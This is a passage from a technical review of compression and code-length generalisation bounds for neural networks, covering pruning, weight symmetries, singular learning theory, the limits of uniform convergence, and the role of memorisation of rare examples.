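| 0.5 | 1.00 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 81% |

Isik and colleagues conclude that a good compressor must prune, either explicitly or as a side effect. The table shows that this matters mainly at very low rates. The conclusion also depends on their assumptions, since for equally important Gaussian weights and squared error, the optimal compressed weights are Gaussian at every positive rate, with no exact zeros.

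They criticise the Gaussian assumption of Gao and colleagues and show that a Laplacian distribution fits the normalised weights of four image classifiers better. Lifar and colleagues found that most weight matrices of Llama-2-7B are close to Gaussian. Both findings could be right, because combining weights from layers with different spreads produces heavy tails even if the weights in each layer are Gaussian.

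The theory also led to a practical algorithm, SuRP, which starts with every weight at zero. At each step, the sender gives the positions of one large positive and one large negative weight, and the receiver moves both by an amount given by a formula. The sender then repeats this on the difference between the original weights and the receiver's version. For very large networks, a single step reduces distortion by nearly as much per bit as theory allows at rates close to zero.

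On CIFAR-10, SuRP was more accurate than five other pruning methods for all four architectures. With 99.53% of its weights removed, a VGG-16 network reached 90.65% accuracy with SuRP and 89.64% with the best alternative. On ImageNet, with 80% of the weights removed, SuRP roughly tied with the best alternative, at 75.54% against 75.60%. These results measure accuracy for a given number of non-zero weights, not for a given number of bits. Isik and colleagues retrained the network after each round of pruning, so the short list of positions no longer described the final weights.

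### Different weights, same function

A limit on the number of bits needed to describe a model's weights includes bits that distinguish between sets of weights that produce the same output. For example, reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 1,000 distinct units has 1000! possible orders, so a code that specifies the order uses log₂(1000!), or about 8,530, bits to do so.

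The sender can save these bits by agreeing on a standard order with the receiver, or by using the choice of order to encode another message, as in the bits-back argument. *Universal and Succinct Source Coding of Deep Neural Networks* (Basu and Varshney, 2018) proves that this saving of log₂(N!) bits applies to a layer with N inputs, N units and random connections, and gives an algorithm that comes within 2 bits of the limit. The saving grows more slowly than the number of possible connections, N², so it is a smaller share of larger layers. With one bit per connection, it is about 22% for 10 units and 0.85% for 1,000.

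The saving also applies to generalisation bounds, because a function's prior probability is the sum of the prior probabilities of all its copies. But for the 1,000-unit layer with 60,000 examples, it lowers the bound on the gap only from 2.40 to 2.39. The saving also requires a code that gives every copy the same length. The random-subspace codes for image classifiers start from one particular initialisation, so a reordered copy of the network would usually have no short description.

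Other symmetries are continuous. After a language model is pruned with SliceGPT, its internal coordinates can be rotated without changing its output. *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs* (2024) uses bits-back coding to exploit this symmetry and reports a saving of 3% to 5% on OPT and Llama-2 models.

Koike-Akino (2026), in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes*, searched for equivalent weights that an ordinary file compressor can store in less space. For SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, this saved 14,416 of 208.5 million bytes, or 0.007%. Symmetry may allow larger savings than this search found.

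Allowing small changes in the predictions reduced file size far more. The file for SmolLM2-360M shrank by 23.3%, while the model's perplexity on WikiText rose by 0.7%. That search dropped up to four low-order bits from weights or set small weights to zero, so most of the reduction came from ordinary lossy compression.

### Singular models and effective dimension

Because different weights can compute the same function, neural networks are singular rather than regular. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the count of parameters with a measure of volume. Consider all weights whose expected log loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, their volume behaves like

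c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. For a regular model with k parameters, this region is an ellipsoid with a volume proportional to ε^(k/2), so λ = k/2. Singular models have a smaller λ, and 2λ serves as their effective dimension.

A larger region of acceptable weights takes fewer bits to specify. Suppose the true function is zero and the model is w₁w₂x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, with both weights between −1 and 1 and an input of variance 1. The log loss is close to its minimum whenever either weight is close to zero. If weights are acceptable when their loss is within 1/10,000 of the minimum, they fill 7.4% of the square of possible weights, so the region takes 3.7 bits to specify. For a regular model with the loss (w₁² + w₂²)/2, acceptable weights fill only 0.016% of the square, and the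 region takes 12.6 bits.

Urdshals and colleagues turn this idea into a two-part code. The sender and receiver agree on a finite set of predictive distributions that covers the model family to within a tolerance proportional to 1/n. Each distribution gets a code length of minus the log of its share of the weight space. They prove that, beyond the bits that the true distribution would need, the model and data together take

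λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a term that stays bounded as n grows. The theorem assumes independent examples and a true distribution that the model can represent exactly. Under similar conditions, Watanabe showed that the expected excess log loss of Bayesian prediction is about λ/n. This replaces k/(2n), but it applies to predictions averaged over many weight settings, not to a single trained network.

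| Model | Weights | Half the number of weights | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular model | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| w₁w₂x, true function zero | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Two-layer linear network, width 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 950 |
| Two-layer linear network, width 100 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 tanh units, true function zero | 2,000 | 1,000 | at most 15.8 |

The linear networks have 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and the true map uses their full width r. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) gives their coefficient as r(200 − r)/2. At width 100, the 20,000 weights determine only a matrix with 10,000 entries, which explains the factor of two.

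The last row follows from a formula in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) for a network with one input and one output. The formula takes the terms x, x³, x⁵ and so on in the expansion of tanh and adds up their exponents until the sum reaches 1,000, the number of input weights. This takes 31 terms and part of the next, so 2λ is at most 31.6. If the true function has ten tanh units instead of none, the same formula limits λ to 25.7. The effective dimension therefore depends on what the network has to learn as well as on its size.

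Kurumadani finds that the formula agrees with known exact values for networks with one input, but can give values that are too high for networks with more inputs. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact values for shallow networks with quadratic activations. No general formula is available for deep nonlinear networks.

### Testing the learning coefficient on Pythia

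Researchers therefore estimate the coefficient for large networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that measures the volume around one trained network, and gave an estimator for it that works for large models. The estimator runs noisy gradient descent near the trained weights and measures how far the loss rises on average. The rise is small if many nearby weights predict equally well.

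Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with the compressibility of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. At successive training checkpoints, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the rise in log loss within 0.5. This number increased with the estimated coefficient, and the relation was close to linear over selected ranges of checkpoints (R² of at least 0.98).

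Other compression methods gave weaker support. Models with higher estimates generally tolerated less matrix factorisation and less noise when it was scaled to each weight. The pattern was less clear for fixed-size noise, and the results of pruning attention heads were too irregular to compare.

The straight lines are weaker evidence for the theory than they look. Both quantities tend to rise during training, so each would correlate with anything else that does. The theory also predicts a different curve. For k weights and a loss tolerance of ε, it gives about

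(λ/k) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight.

The number of bits should therefore be linear in λ, so the number of levels should be exponential in λ. In the plots, the number of levels rises linearly, although linear and exponential growth are hard to tell apart over a short range.

The formula also fails to predict size. The estimated coefficients are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With λ = 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives 0.0000005 bits per weight, while usable rounding takes several bits per weight. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and are probably far from the true values. A tolerance of 0.5 is also far too large for the theory, which describes small ε.

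Even with a correct λ, the formula would not describe ordinary rounding. Its derivation only requires a grid cell to have no more volume than the region of acceptable weights, but a cube can have the same volume as a long, thin region without fitting inside it. If one of two weights has no effect on the loss, the formula gives about 3.3 bits per weight at a tolerance of 1/10,000. A grid with equal spacing needs about 6.6 bits per weight because it also uses bits for the weight that has no effect.

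### Limits on weights and limits on functions

Describing a network's weights can take far more bits than describing its function. Suppose a network has a million random Gaussian input weights, but all its output weights are zero. Reproducing the input weights with a mean squared error of a quarter of their variance takes at least a million bits. Describing the function takes almost no bits, because it is zero everywhere.

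The Laplacian formula of Isik and colleagues gives a lower limit on the bits needed to preserve the weights to a given accuracy, and a compressor that only has to preserve the output may need fewer. The linear formula of Gao and colleagues also limits the bits needed to preserve the function, because linear models with different weights compute different functions whenever every input varies independently. Their weight-importance matrix measures changes in the function too, but the approximation does not give a lower limit on the bits that a deep network needs.

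The learning coefficient also concerns functions, since it depends on all weights that predict almost equally well. However, it describes only how their volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. A PAC-Bayes bound could use the volume itself by spreading the posterior evenly over all weights with a low training loss, but this would require the unknown constant c as well as the learning coefficient.

Nobody knows the minimum number of bits needed to preserve a deep nonlinear network's output to a given accuracy. Every working compressor gives an upper limit, including the requential code of Qiu and colleagues. Proving a matching lower limit for a particular network would require ruling out every shorter program. Without that lower limit, we cannot tell how much a better description would tighten the generalisation bounds.

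## Judging what a compression bound shows

Papers usually lead with a single number, such as an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. What that number means depends on details that a reader can check:

1. Which model and which loss does the bound cover? The model may be a compressed, noisy or smoothed copy of the network. Some bounds hold only on average over many training runs.
2. Which data shaped the prior? The code length leaves out anything learned from them.
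3. Does the code length include every choice that depended on the training data, such as the settings and the positions of the weights that survive pruning?
4. Is the bound vacuous? The fairest comparison is with the best constant guess. If 95% of emails are legitimate, a spam filter that lets everything through is wrong 5% of the time, so an error bound of 10% is useless.
5. Will future data come from the same distribution, and were the training examples independent? Ten thousand frames from one video are closer to one example than to ten thousand.

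The table applies these checks to two bounds. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites the first as evidence that such bounds can be "surprisingly tight". The second is the worked example in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, which uses 3 bits per weight.

| Check | CIFAR-10, 16.6% | Language model, 3.8 nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Network trained on part of the training set | Smoothed model with rounded weights |
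| Loss | Error rate | Log loss |
| Data behind the prior | At least half of the training images | None |
| Bits for the weights | None, because there was no fine-tuning | 3 per weight |
| Random guessing | 90% | 10.8 nats |
| New data covered | Images from the same distribution | Redrawn tokens in training contexts, not new documents |

The 16.6% bound therefore amounts to a held-out test. The comparable figure that counts every bit learned from CIFAR-10 is 58.2%.

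### Comparison with a held-out test

For a finished model and m fresh examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) above the measured error. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(2.996/20,000), or about 0.012. A team that tests 100 models on the same examples and keeps the best needs a union bound, which raises the margin to 0.019.

A code-length bound computed from n training examples gives the same margin as a test on m fresh ones when

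L = (n/m − 1) log₂(1/δ).

With 60,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, L is 21.6 bits, so the whole classifier would have to fit in less than three bytes to match the test set's margin. For the 3,026-bit MNIST network of Lotfi and colleagues, the compression bound from 60,000 training images has the same margin as a test on 86 fresh images. Using a sharper inequality for both barely changes the comparison.

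When labels are scarce, a compression bound lets a study train on all of them, but it matches the margin of a held-out test only if the model is very small. Suppose a study has 200 patients. Holding out 50 gives a margin of 0.17 and shrinks the training set by a quarter. A code-length bound on all 200 matches that margin only if the model fits in 13 bits, which is enough for a rule with a dozen yes-or-no choices but not for a neural network. If unlabelled examples are available, the disagreement method of Bazinet and colleagues also lets the final model train on every label. Their best surrogates were networks trained on random subsets of the data.

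The better reason to want a compression bound is to explain generalisation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) describes a validation set as a measurement after the fact that gives little insight into why an algorithm generalises. A good bound would instead predict how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and help people design new algorithms.

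### When uniform convergence fails

The code-length bound limits the gap of every model in the code at once, an approach called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that this approach can fail even if we consider only the models that training finds.

One experiment used five-layer networks trained on MNIST one image at a time. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell as n^(−0.43), but two bounds based on the size of the weights rose at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

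The main example is a linear classifier for two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine the class, and D noise coordinates, which are Gaussian and unrelated to it. Training starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on each of n examples. The signal then contributes 4y to the classifier's score. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32y, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. On a new input, the noise contribution is random, with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies fewer than one in 20,000 new inputs.

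If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, and the classifier gets every altered example wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the altered set is as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction δ of possible training sets, but some of the sets it keeps will have their altered versions kept too. The bound therefore has to allow for a classifier with a population risk near 0 and an empirical risk of 1, which makes it vacuous.

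The population risk here is lower than the empirical risk, so the difference is in the harmless direction. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument might not apply to a purely one-sided bound, but they know of no existing technique that gives one. The argument does apply to code-length bounds, because Hoeffding's inequality limits both directions equally. If a code fixed in advance gave this classifier a short string, its empirical risk on the altered set could be 1 for only a few unlucky training sets. The formula therefore implies that the code must use about 2.9 bits per training example for most training sets. At that length, even the sharper formula for zero training error is vacuous.

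The argument therefore applies to code-length bounds on the full classifier and, as Nagarajan and Kolter show, to two standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound for a noisy network into one for a single network. It does not affect guarantees for the compressed or noisy networks themselves. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters and a good bound. Nagarajan and Kolter's proof only rules out extending this bound to the original classifier by uniform convergence, although they write that nobody can extend it at all. The two classifiers agree on almost every new input, so the bound could be extended by counting their disagreements on a few thousand unlabelled inputs.

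They found similar behaviour in a trained network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes lay on concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point, although its error on ordinary test data was low. They conjecture that large networks learn a simple overall boundary with small distortions around the training points, and that compression or added noise suppresses the distortions. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

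### A surrogate that discards some of the data

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still be useful if we apply it to a surrogate g instead of the trained model f. The expected gap of f is exactly the sum of three terms:

- the expected population risk of f minus that of g
- the expected gap of g
- the expected empirical risk of g minus that of f.

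They illustrate this with a variant of the counterexample in which the inputs are random bit strings and the label is the majority bit (ignoring ties). The trained classifier has tiny population risk because it is wrong only on the exact opposites of its training strings. But it gets that whole set of opposites wrong, so uniform convergence fails again.

Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by replacing the first k bits of each training string with random ones, so that the errors no longer fall on the exact opposites of the training strings. The replacement leaves the expected population risk unchanged. With 10,000 strings of 100 bits and k = 25, their formula limits the original classifier's expected gap to 0.4%. They also analyse linear regression with more weights than examples, where the surrogate is the model that the same training would have produced from noiseless labels.

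Negrea and colleagues thus agree that uniform convergence fails when applied directly to f. Their method needs a separate argument for the terms that compare f with g. They also warn that the argument becomes circular if g ignores the data, as with the lossy bounds for the convex counterexamples. Like those bounds, the method repairs the theory on problems where the gap was already known to be small. It does not give a number for a real network, because building these surrogates requires knowing the data distribution or the noise-free labels.

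### Limits on any measure of the trained model

Gastpar and colleagues prove a broader limit on any estimate of population risk computed only from the training set and the trained model. In the birthday example, the learner fits its sample perfectly but has an expected population risk of about 1/4. Another learner always returns the same mapping, which happens to be the true one, so its risk is zero. Someone who sees only the sample and a mapping that fits it cannot tell which learner produced the mapping. The best compromise is to estimate about 1/8, which is wrong by about 1/8 in either case.

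The same provably happens for any class of models whose VC dimension is large and at least 2n. For a large share of learners and distributions, every such estimate is wrong by about 1/8 or more.

Knowing the training algorithm does not remove the problem. In one example, the algorithm has too few samples to identify a linear function modulo 11, so its choice is biased towards functions from a certain family. The population risk is zero if the true function is in that family, but otherwise the algorithm may return a wrong function, which has a risk of 10/11. The samples can look the same in both cases. Any estimate of the risk is therefore wrong by about 0.45 or more with a probability above 0.4, so no estimate does much better than picking one of the two possible risks at random.

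Code-length bounds remain valid under these results, but they can be tight only if the code suits the data. Choosing a code therefore means assuming which patterns are likely. Gastpar and colleagues recommend stating such assumptions explicitly, whether they concern the data or the algorithm. They argue that their theorem covers the compression bound of Arora and colleagues, but accept that others may disagree. The limit on tightness does not apply to a held-out test because it uses labels that were not used in training.

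Large experiments also found that measures that work in one setting often fail in another. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks and found that some failed surprisingly badly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tested 24 measures derived from that study. Each always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one experimental setting, though most correctly predicted the effect of adding training data. Zhang and Louis add in *Position* that small changes to training can alter or even reverse many measures while barely affecting performance. A high correlation in one set of experiments, like the one Yang and colleagues found for prequential regret, therefore needs testing in others.

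### Rare cases and memorisation

The linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter has a small gap but no short code, so compressibility is not necessary for a small gap. Compressibility may not be desirable either. Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data have a long tail of rare cases, the model with the lowest population risk has to memorise its data.

A collection of bird photographs, for instance, may show some species only once. Memorising the label of that one photograph noticeably improves predictions if the species makes up about 1/n of the population, where n is the number of photographs, but gains almost nothing if the species is far rarer. The learner can't tell from one photograph which case it is in, so the best learner memorises the label in both.

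Feldman calculates how much error a learner adds by not memorising the labels of one-of-a-kind examples, using 50,000 training examples in ten classes. The examples come from 50,000 possible kinds, and the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one of their kind. Each of these that the learner fails to fit adds an average of at least 0.47/n to its expected error, where n is the number of training examples. A learner that guesses these labels instead of memorising them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15%.

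The example assumes that the labels of rare cases cannot be predicted from the other examples, so any code needs at least about 28,000 bits on average to store the 8,500 memorised labels. With that many bits, even the formula for zero training error gives a bound of at least about 39% for a learner whose true error is 15%.

Feldman measures memorisation by how much more likely the trained model is to predict an example's label correctly when that example is in the training set. The average of this measure over examples and training sets is exactly the expected generalisation gap. When rare cases matter, the best learner can therefore have a substantial gap, and a learner with a smaller gap may be worse.

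Experiments on differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the trained model, are consistent with this. In results that Feldman cites, private training reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and 82.7% on SVHN, compared with 99.2% and 92.8% for the same models without privacy. The noise that private training adds may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found more direct evidence: removing memorised examples from the training set significantly reduced accuracy. They also found pairs of unusual, similar-looking images in which the prediction for a test image depended on a single training image.

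Feldman's theory implies that limiting memorisation through compression can harm rare groups most, and an average error rate can hide this harm. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to more typical datasets.

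### Why training finds compressible models

A short code shows that the gap is small, but it does not explain why training found a model that has one. Wilson argues that compression nevertheless explains much of what people find mysterious about large networks. A model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still tend toward simple solutions, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with their order. It fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise perfectly.

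Code length differs sharply between real and random labels, whereas VC dimension is the same for both. This is a good answer to the claim that large networks are not simple by any formal measure.

The polynomial is less helpful for explaining how networks come to be simple, because its bias towards simplicity comes from an explicit penalty, whereas ordinary training does not penalise code length. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger models seem to be more strongly biased towards compressible solutions. One possible answer is that, as a network grows, the weight settings that fit the training data and generalise increasingly outnumber those that fit it but generalise poorly. Wilson cites as support an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until a setting fitted the training data. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ordinarily trained ones.

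If this answer is right, it also gives a bound. Suppose one random setting in a million fits the training data. A PAC-Bayes posterior spread over those settings has a KL divergence from the prior of ln 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, regardless of the training algorithm. But for a large network and a full-sized data set, the fraction is far too small to measure by random guessing.

The evidence that larger models are more compressible is also mixed. Wilson writes that recent bounds become tighter as models grow. This is true of the bounds for the Pythia models, but their training data grew in proportion to their size. When the amount of data was fixed, the CIFAR-10 and token-level bounds of Lotfi and colleagues got worse as models grew. The requential code of Qiu and colleagues supports Wilson better, because it gives larger models shorter descriptions than smaller ones with the same loss.
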